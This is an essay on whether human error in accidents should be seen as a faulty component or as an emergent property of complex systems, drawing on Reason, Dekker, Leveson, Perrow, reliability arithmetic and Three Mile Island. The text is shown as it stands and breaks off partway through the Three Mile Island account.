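# Human error as an emergent property of complex systems

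## Human error treated as a faulty part

Human error is a label for an action that someone judges to have departed from what the person intended, what a rule required or what other people expected. Accident investigators apply it to pilots, nurses, drivers and control-room staff, and newspapers and courts use it to explain why things went wrong. Specialists in ergonomics and human factors, who study how people work with equipment, procedures and each other, have researched it since the 1940s. In the early 1980s some of them began to argue that the label explains very little. What people do at work depends on their tools, rules, colleagues and management, and these researchers came to regard errors as products of the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the people, technology and organisation working towards some purpose.

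The component view explains a failure by finding the part that malfunctioned, whether that part is a bolt or a pilot. Most people find this approach obvious, but people who hold the systems view object to it. They explain failure by how the parts interact, so they have to analyze the whole system. They often call error an emergent property, meaning roughly that it belongs to the whole system and not to any single part. The component view still has considerable strengths, and the objections to it make little sense until one has seen how it is applied.

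### What the phrase refers to

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti pointed out in 2001 that people use "human error" to mean a cause, a process or a consequence. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of some sixty years of theory and method, describes what goes wrong in each case.

When error is treated as a cause, it explains why an accident happened, and investigators tend to stop once they have an explanation. After a train derailed at Santiago de Compostela in 2013, Spain's railway accident commission concentrated on the driver's error. When error is treated as a process, it is the act itself, whatever the result, such as flipping the wrong switch or skipping a step. This use needs some standard of the right way to do the job, but people routinely depart from the official way without harm, often to good effect. When error is treated as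 a consequence, it means the harm. Read and colleagues find this use in *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report on American healthcare. *To Err Is Human* called for changes to the whole system of care, but it conflated medical harm with medical error and so drew attention back to the individual doctor or nurse. A patient can easily be unharmed by a wrong dose or suffer after faultless treatment.

People shift between these meanings without noticing. They go, often without further evidence, from saying "the pilot pressed the wrong switch", which describes an act, to saying "the crash was due to pilot error", which names a cause.

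Most safety professionals classify unsafe acts using the terms of the British psychologist James Reason. He defined error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal", a definition now used even in chiropractic, where *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* relies on it. A plan can fail because the action goes wrong or because the plan itself was wrong. A slip is an action that the person did not intend, such as pulling the lever next to the one they reached for. A lapse is a failure of memory. A mistake is an action that follows a bad plan: the person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one, or reasons from an incomplete understanding of an unfamiliar situation. Reason kept violations separate because they involve breaking a rule on purpose. They range from routine short cuts that everyone on the shift takes to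 sabotage.

Lapses can kill people. A NASA presentation (2009) listed 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed primarily to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. Some crews in that period took off without setting the flaps, and the warning system also failed.

### The case for looking for the broken part

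According to *Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems*, investigators before and just after the Second World War could often correctly trace a mechanical accident to the failure of one simple component. For example, if the restraining bolts on a boiler are too weak for the pressure, the boiler explodes, and stronger bolts solve the problem. Looking for a faulty part suits machines whose parts affect one another in few and visible ways.

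Investigators still hope to find one broken part that explains an accident. After a Trans World Airlines Boeing 747 crashed off New York, they spoke of searching for the "eureka part", but they never found it (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011, *The complexity of failure*). Dekker and colleagues call this thinking Newtonian because it assumes that the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts.

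Extending the method to people is reasonable. If a human part of the operation keeps failing, it helps to know how it fails and how often. Taxonomies of error describe how. In 1962 Payne and Altman sorted errors into input (the person misperceives something), mediation (the person misjudges it) and output (the hand does the wrong thing). A widely used modern scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. With a shared scheme, analysts can compare many accidents and look for patterns that no single investigation would reveal. Dekker and Hollnagel objected in 2004 that such categories amount to a folk theory of the mind. Nobody observes such an "error" directly. The analyst infers it from what happened, then uses it to explain what happened without saying how the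 error led to the outcome.

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make errors. Alan Swain, one of its founders, defined human reliability as a person's ability to perform a given task without error, within a definite time and under stated requirements. The analyst identifies what people have to do, models the actions that matter most, and gives each a probability of failure, much as an engineer would for a valve. The analyst usually starts with a baseline rate for that kind of task and adjusts it for conditions such as noise, fatigue or time pressure. Suppose people get a routine task wrong twice in a hundred attempts, and the analyst judges that time pressure in a particular control room makes failure five times as likely. The estimated probability of failure is then 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. If harm also requires a protective valve to stick, which happens once in every thousand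 times it is needed, and the two failures are independent, the combined probability is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand.

This arithmetic helps a designer consider, before anyone gets hurt, whether to spend the next pound on a second valve or a clearer display. Its weakness is in the inputs. Read and colleagues report long-standing doubts about the error probabilities and about whether the methods are reliable and valid. Some specialists, including David Embrey, would rather use the methods to identify possible errors without estimating their probabilities. Some critics are also practitioners. In 1983 Hollnagel questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon at all, but in 1998 he published CREAM, a method for analysing human reliability that is now by far the most cited of the twelve error methods Read and colleagues reviewed.

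### What the percentages count

Most people encounter the component view through percentages of accidents linked to people. *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* gives typical figures. It attributes more than 60% of flight accidents directly or indirectly to human error, and links human actions to more than 90% of accidents in nuclear plants, 80% in petrochemicals and 75% at sea. Advocates of stricter rules, or of replacing people with automation, rely on figures like these.

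Some figures for human error seem to have been calculated by subtracting mechanical failures from the total. Dell (1999), drawing on Boeing, attributed less than 12% of airline accidents to mechanical failure and 88% to failure of "the human elements". Because these figures add up to 100%, they leave no room for accidents caused by weather or by a poor match between a competent crew and a sound aircraft.

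Holden (2009), in *People or systems?*, an article on the persistence of person-centred thinking in safety management, gives figures on how investigators explain aviation accidents. As Dekker and colleagues report them, investigators attributed 96% of the US aviation accidents they examined between 1999 and 2006 in large part to the flight crew, and in 81% people were the only reported cause. "Crew failure" or a similar term appeared in 74% of the statements of probable cause. The sample was small. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, give the 96% as 26 accidents out of 27, so the 81% must be 22, and a single accident changes the result by almost four points. More importantly, Holden counted investigators' verdicts, so his figures are good evidence of what investigators write, and he used them to show how readily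 people blame people. Using the figures as evidence about pilots requires assuming that the verdicts were right.

In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson concluded that the standard complaint that investigators stop once they have someone to blame was false of the investigations they studied. They reviewed 114 full reports on major accidents that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted between 1996 and 2004. Each researcher separately identified and sorted the causes in the Board's conclusions. In the 30 aviation reports, individuals were among the causes in 70% or 73%, depending on which researcher was counting, and organisations in 63%. Across all 114 reports, organisations were cited more often than individuals, at 77% or 83% against 59% or 67%. Only 15 or 16 reports cited an individual and no organisation.

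Holden's period and theirs overlap by six years, so a change in how Americans fly is unlikely to explain the gap. It must come largely from the choice of accidents and the rules for sorting causes. The highway reports show how much those rules matter. Human error made up about a third of all the causes cited in them, yet it appeared in 67% or 71% of the reports, depending on the analyst. A writer could use correct figures from the same 21 reports to play human error down or up. Careful readers can also disagree about a single sentence. When the Board attributed a collision to a truck driver's "inability to stop" on badly maintained brakes, one analyst recorded a human error and the other did not.

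Holloway and Johnson left out the Board's shorter accident briefs and made no claim about them. This omission matters because major inquiries are where investigators have the time and money to look beyond the cockpit. In an earlier aviation study by Holloway and Johnson (2004), human error was the most common single factor, and wider problems of management and regulation tended to appear as contributory causes, ranked below the primary one. Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist who co-wrote *State of science*, told the technology publisher O'Reilly that the ranking is arbitrary. He said that investigators who have to pick a primary cause tend to choose the one nearest the accident in time and space, which is usually a person at the controls.

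The best-known figure of this kind comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which in 2018 assigned the "critical reason" for 94% of crashes to the driver. The press turned this into the claim that human error causes 94% of serious accidents, but the critical reason is often just the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. The driver is nearly always the last person able to act, so the percentage is almost certain to be high. The figure doesn't show whether a different junction, car or speed limit would have prevented the crash.

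Read and colleagues give a further reason why errors are counted against the front-line operator, the person closest to the hazard. Operators work under detailed rules, so it is easy to see when they break one. A manager who goes without extra staff because the budget can't afford them has broken no rule and seems only to have made a trade-off. Operators also make trade-offs, such as between speed and care, but theirs look like errors because there are rules to judge them against.

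### The B-17 and the landing gear

The classic case against blaming only the operator, and one of the oldest, involves the Boeing B-17, a bomber that crash-landed unusually often. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist, joined the aero-medical laboratory of the US Army's air force and investigated the problem. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, side by side, and used one after the other. During landing, when they were busiest, pilots were retracting the wheels by mistake instead of the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear control and a wedge shape to the flap control so that pilots could tell them apart by touch.

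Paul Fitts and Richard Jones extended this work in 1947. They put "pilot errors" in quotation marks and reported that practically all air force pilots sometimes made errors with cockpit controls, "regardless of experience or skill". If nearly all pilots make these errors, removing the careless ones will not help much. Read and colleagues report that the errors virtually disappeared after the controls were redesigned. They give no crash counts from before and after, but it is hard to dispute that the redesign was the cause, since the pilots were the same and only the controls had changed.

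In Reason's terms, the B-17 pilots were making slips, and a statistician of the time could justifiably have recorded every one as pilot error. That label would have described the act correctly but would not have helped prevent more slips. Much the same can happen with modern devices. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on errors caused by bad design, describes systems that mishandle a user's attempt to correct an entry and then log the garbled result as what the user asked for. Investigators who trust the log will attribute the error to the user.

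Even the small problem that Chapanis fixed with a piece of rubber was an interaction between two matching switches, a fixed order of use and a pilot with too much to do. Neither switch was broken, and each would have been harmless on its own. A defender of the component view could still say, with some justification, that the switch panel was the faulty part and that Chapanis found and fixed it, although "design error" can be used as carelessly as "pilot error".

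### Four ways to look at a mix-up

Read and colleagues sort approaches to error into four perspectives. These perspectives can be compared using a case that Bracco and Ivaldi use, in which a nurse picks up the wrong one of two drugs in similar packaging.

The mechanistic perspective, which comes from engineering, treats human behaviour as predictable enough to calculate with. Human reliability analysis fits this perspective and can be used to estimate, for example, how many mix-ups to expect in ten thousand doses. From the individual perspective, the problem is the nurse, who was careless and needs retraining or discipline. Read and colleagues consider this view outdated in their own field but still dominant in road safety, where the standard remedies are driver education and enforcement. From the interactionist perspective, the mix-up is still the cause of the harm, but the ward's packaging,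 rush and staffing contributed to it. This account usually runs in a straight line from conditions to error to harm, and it rarely includes factors outside the hospital.

The systems perspective shifts the focus from the nurse's action to how the hospital buys drugs, how the manufacturer designs its boxes, what the regulator allows, and the improvised checks by which nurses catch most mix-ups on ordinary days. These affect one another, and each may be sensible on its own. Dekker summarises the view: "Human error is a symptom of trouble deeper inside the system." None of the twelve error methods in *State of science* works at this level, so analysts need other tools.

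### What the concept is good for

The concept of error still describes well what happens when people do something they did not mean to do, such as when a pilot raises the wheels by accident. Separating unintended acts from deliberate violations can protect people from unjust blame. Designers also need a list of likely errors to build equipment that tolerates them. *Errors and Action Monitoring* reports that the brain has several mechanisms that take account of errors at different stages of turning perception into movement. This suggests that errors are part of the brain's normal working and that designers should plan for errors to occur. The ergonomist W. T. Singleton observed in 1973 that skilled operators are effective more because they correct errors than because they avoid them.

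Specialists still disagree about whether to use the term "human error". Some keep it because they think people must talk about error to learn from it, some use it only with outsiders, and some have dropped it because they consider it harmful. Read and colleagues expect the last group to grow.

The harder disagreement is about how to explain accidents. The NTSB's reports on major accidents already name organisations more often than individuals, and HFACS has a level for organisational influences. Both practices are compatible with the component view, since an investigator can simply add "inadequate oversight" to the list of broken parts. Bracco and Ivaldi warn of investigators who merely move the blame from operators to managers, or who chase causes as general as "organisational culture". They note that Reason himself came to worry that the shift away from blaming individuals had gone too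 far, leaving nobody accountable for anything. Almost any accident has a bad budget or a weak regulator somewhere behind it, but so do many operations that never have an accident. Read and colleagues make the stronger claim that the systems perspective can explain accidents in which people at every level did their jobs normally and there was no underlying error to find. If they are right, a list of faults could not explain such accidents, however long it was. Otherwise, the systems view may have given investigators more causes to list rather than a better explanation.

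## What it means to call an error an emergent property

Safety researchers who call human error emergent mean that something about it belongs to the whole system, but they differ about what. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020), a safety engineer at MIT, applies the word to safety, which she treats as a property that a system has only as a whole. Dekker and colleagues apply it to performance and to accidents. The word is hard to apply to a single act, such as picking up the wrong box, because an individual nurse performs it. But the arrangement of the ward can affect how often nurses pick up the wrong box, and how often a patient then gets the wrong drug. The sensible reading of "errors are emergent" is therefore a claim about the rate of errors and the harm that follows from them. How strong that claim is depends on the definition of emergence, and definitions range from ones that make emergence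 trivial to ones that make it nearly miraculous.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers call something emergent when it depends on its parts but is partly independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which consists of air, dust and debris, but which a meteorologist can understand fairly well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers disagree mostly about how much independence the word requires.

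On the loosest definition, a property is emergent if the whole has it and no part does. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, objects that filing cabinets and decks of cards would then have plenty of emergent properties. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, offers a somewhat tighter test, which he thinks is what most scientists have in mind. The property must depend on how the parts fit together. An aircraft's weight fails this test because it is the sum of the components' weights, however they are arranged. The suit order of a sorted deck still passes, so the test is not very demanding. A property that passes can still be explained by the parts, as long as the explanation includes their arrangement.

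Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives a stricter definition. It concerns systems with many small parts and a rule that fixes how those parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if it follows from that rule and the external conditions, including the starting position, "but only by simulation". This means that no formula can predict the state without someone running the system step by step.

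Bedau illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. The only rules are that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly across the board and throws off smaller patterns as it goes. Bedau knows of no way to find out whether it will grow for ever except to let it run. It settles down after 1,103 steps. He insists that the need to run it has nothing to do with human ignorance, since even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate the game, though it would do so faster.

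Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, for high-level facts that are unexpected given the low-level principles but still deducible from them. They differ, for example, on the glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life that moves diagonally across the board forever if nothing gets in its way. Chalmers counts gliders as weakly emergent because nobody would expect them from the rule. Bedau treats the path of a lone glider as easy to work out, so it hardly meets his definition. The difference matters for accidents because surprise depends on the observer, and a failure that surprises an airline's directors may not surprise its mechanics. Chalmers accepts that this makes emergence partly psychological.

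Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from all the truths about its parts and their interactions. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He considers quantum measurement the likeliest place to find a high-level event that changes what its parts do in ways the ordinary low-level laws don't cover. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and can't find a thriving research programme that uses it.

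Accidents are poor candidates for strong emergence, even if consciousness is strongly emergent and the systems include conscious people such as pilots and nurses. Chalmers holds that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could in principle deduce everything else, including the facts of economics. Such a being could presumably deduce the facts about a plane crash too.

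### A machine and its reviewer

Emergence can be undramatic. In an example with invented numbers, a machine fills in 1,000 forms and gets 10% of them wrong. A person reviews every form and catches 90% of the 100 wrong ones, so 10 get through, or 1% of the total.

The firm then buys a better machine, which gets only 2% of forms wrong. If the machine and the reviewer were parts with fixed failure rates, the share of bad forms getting through would be 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or two in every thousand. But the reviewer used to see an error in one form out of ten and now sees one in fifty. The reviewer starts to skim and catches only 40% of the errors. Out of 1,000 forms, 20 are wrong, the reviewer catches 8, and 12 get through. The new machine makes a fifth as many errors as the old one, but the share of forms that get through with errors has risen from 1% to 1.2%.

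The 1.2% error rate is a property of the machine and the reviewer together. The machine has its own error rate of 2%, but the reviewer has no rate of letting errors through until there is something to review. Testing them separately would not have revealed the problem. A bench test of the new machine would correctly have given 2%, and a test of the reviewer on forms from the old machine would correctly have shown that the reviewer caught 90% of errors. Combining these results predicts that 0.2% of forms will have uncaught errors, a sixth of the actual rate. This calculation wrongly treats the 90% as a property of the reviewer alone, when it depended on the reviewer working with a machine that often went wrong.

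The result can still be calculated. If *e* is the machine's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, the rate of errors getting through is *e* × (1 − *c*). The only complication is that *c* changes when *e* does. Before buying the new machine, the manager could have calculated that, at an error rate of 2%, it would improve on the old result of 1% only if the reviewer kept catching more than half of the errors, since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Finding out whether real reviewers slacken as much as this one requires measurement.

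The example passes Wimsatt's test, and it meets Chalmers's looser definition of weak emergence if the result surprises people. It fails Bedau's definition because a single multiplication gives the result. To meet that definition, the example would need more feedback. The reviewer's attention might rise after every catch and fade between catches, while the machine learned from both the reviewer's corrections and the errors the reviewer missed. With enough feedback of this kind, nobody could predict the eventual rate without running the whole system. Neither version is close to strong emergence.

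### What the safety researchers need from the word

Leveson's argument needs only the modest sense of emergence. She contrasts the weight of an aircraft with gridlock on a road. Nobody can predict gridlock by measuring individual cars and combining the results, because it depends on the number of lanes, the time of day, how many people want to travel, and whether earlier jams have persuaded some of them to take the train. Engineers traditionally study components one at a time and then combine the results. Leveson says this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do in the whole, there are no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, and the interactions can be examined two at a time. The reviewer in the example doesn't meet the condition of behaving the same way alone. Leveson calls a property emergent when it doesn't meet these conditions.

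Leveson does not think that emergence makes an outcome mysterious. Erik Hollnagel had argued that causal explanations are inappropriate for emergent outcomes and perhaps impossible. Leveson replies that interactions cause these outcomes, and that she can explain why Interstate 5 in Seattle jams every weekday at rush hour. She adds that in forty years she has met hardly any accidents that investigators could not explain, apart from a few that nobody investigated properly and some old ones that involved physics nobody yet understood. This is the testimony of one engineer, though an unusually experienced one, and it comes mainly from designed systems.

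Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the idea to AI using their own definition. They call safety emergent because its description is short at the level of the whole system and needlessly complicated at the level of components. This definition alone concerns only convenience, since someone with enough patience might still be able to write out the component-level description. Their practical argument is that good benchmark scores for a model cannot establish that the deployed system is safe. That argument rests on the interactions between the model, its users and the organisation around it, which make safety emergent in Wimsatt's sense. They do not need a stronger sense, since they call it a misconception that the famous industrial disasters came from inherently unforeseeable interactions.

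Dekker and colleagues seem to be claiming strong emergence when they write that accidents cannot be predicted from the parts of a system and that the behaviour of the whole cannot be reduced to that of the parts. But they also concede that a system's large-scale behaviour results only from its small-scale activities, given that these respond to one another, to the surroundings and to the state of the whole. For example, an airline's reputation for punctuality can put pressure on a dispatcher, but it does so through emails, bosses and league tables. This kind of influence is compatible with Bedau's weak emergence, and their concession leaves them no grounds for claiming anything stronger.

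They also restrict emergence to complex systems, as distinct from complicated ones. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity and one of the paper's three authors, helped to develop this distinction. A jet airliner is complicated. It has a huge number of parts, and perhaps no one person understands all of it, but engineers can take it apart, reassemble it and in principle describe it completely. It becomes part of a complex system once an airline flies it, with tired crews, different languages, uneven training and procedures that slowly change in use. In a complex system, each part responds to local conditions without information about the whole. The system's boundaries are vague, and its history affects its current behavior.

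Dekker and colleagues illustrate the role of history with the Singapore Airlines jet that tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei in 2000. An important taxiway light had burnt out. They point out that international airport design rules did not bind Taiwan, because its conflict with China had kept it out of the United Nations, and they trace this back to Mao and Chiang Kai-shek. The example is striking, but it also shows how hard it is to know where to stop tracing causes. Lights also burn out at airports that must follow the rules, and Dekker and colleagues give no evidence that anyone would have replaced this one sooner if Taiwan had been a member.

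Leveson thinks the distinction is no help with engineered systems. She separates systems theory, which Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Norbert Wiener developed in the mid-twentieth century for biology and engineering, from complexity theory, a later offshoot associated with the Santa Fe Institute. Both deal with emergence, feedback and nonlinear interaction. On her account, complexity theorists sort systems into simple, complicated, complex and chaotic, and find emergence only in the last two. In systems theory any system can have emergent properties, so an airliner has them before it leaves the factory. She also considers complexity theory suited to things that nobody designed, such as the weather or some communities, where order appears spontaneously and prediction is very hard. Aircraft do not rearrange themselves spontaneously, and regulators and management structures are mostly designed too.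 She thinks engineers can usually predict the emergent behaviour of their designs.

Much here depends on how closely an organisation keeps to its design. Leveson herself cites Jens Rasmussen's hypothesis that systems move towards higher risk under competitive pressure, and she wants organisations to have procedures for detecting unplanned changes. Unlike a management chart, most of the short cuts people take on a busy night are not designed, so the complexity theorists' picture seems to fit them better.

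### The argument against one true story

Dekker and colleagues use complexity to reach a conclusion that Leveson would not accept. They identify five "Newtonian" assumptions behind ordinary accident investigation and reject each one.

1. A whole fails because some part of it failed. They answer that an accident can come from parts doing their normal work. Their example is Scott Snook's study of two US fighter jets that shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook kept looking for a culprit and each time came away without one.
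2. Every effect has a definite cause, and big effects have big causes. They answer that tiny differences can lead to huge ones. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA had gradually come to treat strikes by falling foam as a maintenance matter and no longer as a danger to the flight. It was one decision among tens of thousands like it.
3. Anyone who knows enough about the present can foresee harm. The law of negligence relies on this, and so do traffic laws that tell motorists to choose a speed at which they can stop before any obstacle. They answer that nobody can know that much about a complex system, so people can foresee only probabilities.
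4. Investigators can start from the outcome and work back through the events that led to it. They answer that the system has already changed by the time anyone investigates, and that unwritten routines and passing remarks leave little trace.
5. With enough facts and good methods, investigators can arrive at a complete and true account. They answer that any description leaves out most of the system, and that what it keeps depends on the position and purposes of whoever is describing it.

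They conclude that an investigation "can never uncover one true story of what happened". Investigators should collect many accounts, value the differences between them, and keep every finding open to revision.

Some of the views that Dekker and colleagues criticize are easier to attack than others. Leveson denies that engineers believe causes must match their effects in size, although Hollnagel had also described this belief as common. Their evidence about investigators is better. During the search for the "eureka part" of the TWA 747, the chairman of the NTSB said that his agency's credibility was at stake. Dekker and colleagues also overstate their own case when they read Snook as finding that bad effects can happen with no causes. The fighter pilots caused the shootdown by firing on the helicopters, but Snook could not find anything abnormal enough to blame.

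Weak emergence supports one part of the argument, the doubts about foresight. If the only way to derive an outcome is to run the system, and nobody can list the starting conditions, no manager can work out next year's accident in advance. Estimates of probability may still be very accurate. Leveson, for example, knows there will be a jam on Interstate 5 without being able to say which driver will brake first.

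It can also be impossible to work out a weakly emergent system's past from its present state, even when its rules are simple. In the Game of Life, a single living cell on an otherwise empty board dies at the next step, and so do two living cells side by side. An investigator who sees only the resulting empty board cannot tell which of the two boards came before, even with complete knowledge of the rules. Only one of them did, and a photograph of the earlier board would show which. Similarly, missing evidence after a crash can leave several histories possible even though only one took place, which is a good reason to fit flight recorders.

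So weak emergence alone does not establish that an accident in a complex system has no one true story. On Bedau's definition, the outcome follows from the parts and their circumstances whether or not anyone ever derives it. To reach their conclusion, Dekker and colleagues add a premise from cybernetics about what observers can know. They argue that an observer has access only to his or her own inputs and outputs, never to an external reality, so when observers disagree there is no objective way to decide who is right. This premise does not depend on complexity and applies equally to a boiler with weak bolts. If it is true, even the simplest accident has no one true story, and the argument does not need the contrast between simple machines and complex systems.

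The premise also fits badly with other things they write. They deny that all descriptions are equally good, and they tell investigators to revise a conclusion when its flaws become clear. They can say that some accounts are richer, or more useful to a particular audience. But if an investigator reports that a taxiway light had burnt out when it was in fact working, the report is wrong for every audience.

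It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that several explanations of an accident can be true at once. The crew at Taipei chose a closed runway, the light had burnt out, and Taiwan was outside the international rules. Which of these facts a report puts first will depend on whether its reader trains pilots, maintains airports or negotiates treaties. Leveson also allows for this kind of choice. She treats a system as an abstraction whose boundary observers draw to suit their purposes, but she holds that the components inside the boundary exist regardless. That is enough to justify asking many people what happened, and investigators can still tell some of them that they are mistaken.

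### Interactions as conditional probabilities

A defender of the component view can accept the reviewer example and reply that it only calls for better arithmetic. Engineers have long known that one failure can make another more likely. To find the probability that two things both fail, they multiply the probability of the first failure by the probability of the second given the first. That conditional probability accounts for the interaction, and the rest of the method stays the same.

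Human reliability analysts already account for dependence between people's actions. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed with Henry Guttmann for nuclear power plants, has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Suppose an operator makes an error with probability 0.003, and a colleague who checks the work would miss it with probability *N* = 0.1 if the check were independent of the operator's action. The analyst judges how strongly the check depends on the first action and picks the corresponding formula.

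| Dependence | Probability that the check fails, given the error | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* = 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 = 0.145 | 0.000435 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 ≈ 0.229 | about 0.00069 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 = 0.55 | 0.00165 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.003 |

Under high dependence the combined failure is 5.5 times as likely as it would be if the two people worked independently. The formula for high dependence puts the chance of a missed check halfway between *N* and 1, so it never falls below one half, however good the colleague is. If training cuts the colleague's own miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the combined probability falls by 90% under independence but by only about 8% under high dependence, from 0.00165 to about 0.00152. The firm would do better to make the check more independent, perhaps by having the colleague work from separate instruments,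 than to make the colleague more careful.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks emergence makes accidents impossible to calculate, but it is weaker as a defence of the component view. The 0.55 is a property of the operator and the colleague in a particular arrangement, so an analyst who studied each alone could not find it. The defender can still multiply the probabilities but has to give up the idea that each person brings a fixed error rate to the job, which was what made people seem comparable to valves.

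Nobody documented a technical reason for the values in the formulas for the five levels. The THERP handbook recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have kept using them unchanged. The formulas also cover only cases in which one failure makes the next more likely. Herberger and Boring compare THERP with the full range of probabilistic dependence, which includes negative dependence, where success leads to later error or error to later success. The invented reviewer is closer to this pattern, because the machine's good record makes the reviewer miss things.

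Reliability analysts have been moving towards modelling the interactions themselves. In SPAR-H, an established method, analysts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate a probability for each error and then adjust it for dependence on earlier errors. In a newer NRC model, they consider how the failure of one action changes the context for the next. A first failure might leave people with less time or a misleading picture of the plant, so the analyst adjusts the factors that influence the second action. This differs from Leveson's approach partly in emphasis, although she also distrusts probabilities for complex systems and prefers to look for hazards in the design.

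Knowing which interactions to include remains difficult. If a person's chance of error depends on ten conditions, each present or absent, a complete table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and nobody will have data for most of them. Analysts therefore choose the few conditions they think matter. If they overlook how a better machine affects its reviewer, they will multiply 0.02 by 0.10 and report that two forms in a thousand get through when the true figure is twelve, and they won't be able to detect the mistake from the arithmetic.

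## Accidents in which every part works as specified

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that in some systems no analyst, however careful, can list all the interactions that matter. After preparing a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, he published his argument in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Leveson later made the stronger claim that a system can fail even when every part meets its specification. If either is right, a crew can follow its training and still damage the plant.

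### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The first of the two variables in Perrow's theory is interactive complexity. A system has it if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so trouble in the later stage can show up unexpectedly in the earlier one. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle does not combine in surprising ways with one near the end.

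A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and its only backups are the ones its designers provided. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the class can wait a week.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* combines the two variables in a chart, from which these examples come.

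| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies |

Perrow expects the worst trouble in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows two or more small failures to combine in a way that baffles the operators, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they can work out what is happening. He calls the result a system accident, and describes it as "normal" because it is an inescapable part of such a system, even if very rare. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the systems of this kind that could kill hundreds of people at once.

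Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the concepts are badly defined and that the theory covers very few accidents. Perrow's own entry partly supports the first complaint, because he initially lists air transport, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems, but later explains that separation rules and narrow routes have loosened the coupling somewhat. Without an agreed measure, a defender of the theory can explain away any system with a good safety record by deciding afterwards that it was loosely coupled. Perrow replies that Wolf and Berniker measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and found support for the theory. This evidence is encouraging but covers only one industry.

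Perrow largely concedes the second complaint. He says that accidents caused by component failures are vastly more common than system accidents, and that they are preventable. He doesn't count the Challenger shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. His examples also give little reason to think that system accidents, though rare, are important because they are the worst ones. By his figures, the gas leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, whereas the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects from his main example.

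Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Perrow warns that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause accidents. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an additional safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept this example but think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, or adding backups. Engineers can also use less hazardous materials, remove needless complexity or loosen the coupling.

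This criticism is a little unfair to the encyclopedia entry, in which Perrow himself recommends loosening the coupling. For instance, he sees no engineering need to store spent nuclear fuel on top of the plant. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often a simpler design can do the same job at a price people will pay. Dulac and colleagues think it usually can, while Perrow stresses the loss of efficiency.

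### Three Mile Island, step by step

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the water circulating through it became hotter and expanded. The rising pressure opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. The equipment was working as designed, but the fuel was still giving off heat and needed cooling.

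Thirteen seconds into the Three Mile Island accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the signal to close had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light worked as designed, but it was designed to show the command and not the valve's position. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the plant had added the light only after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier.

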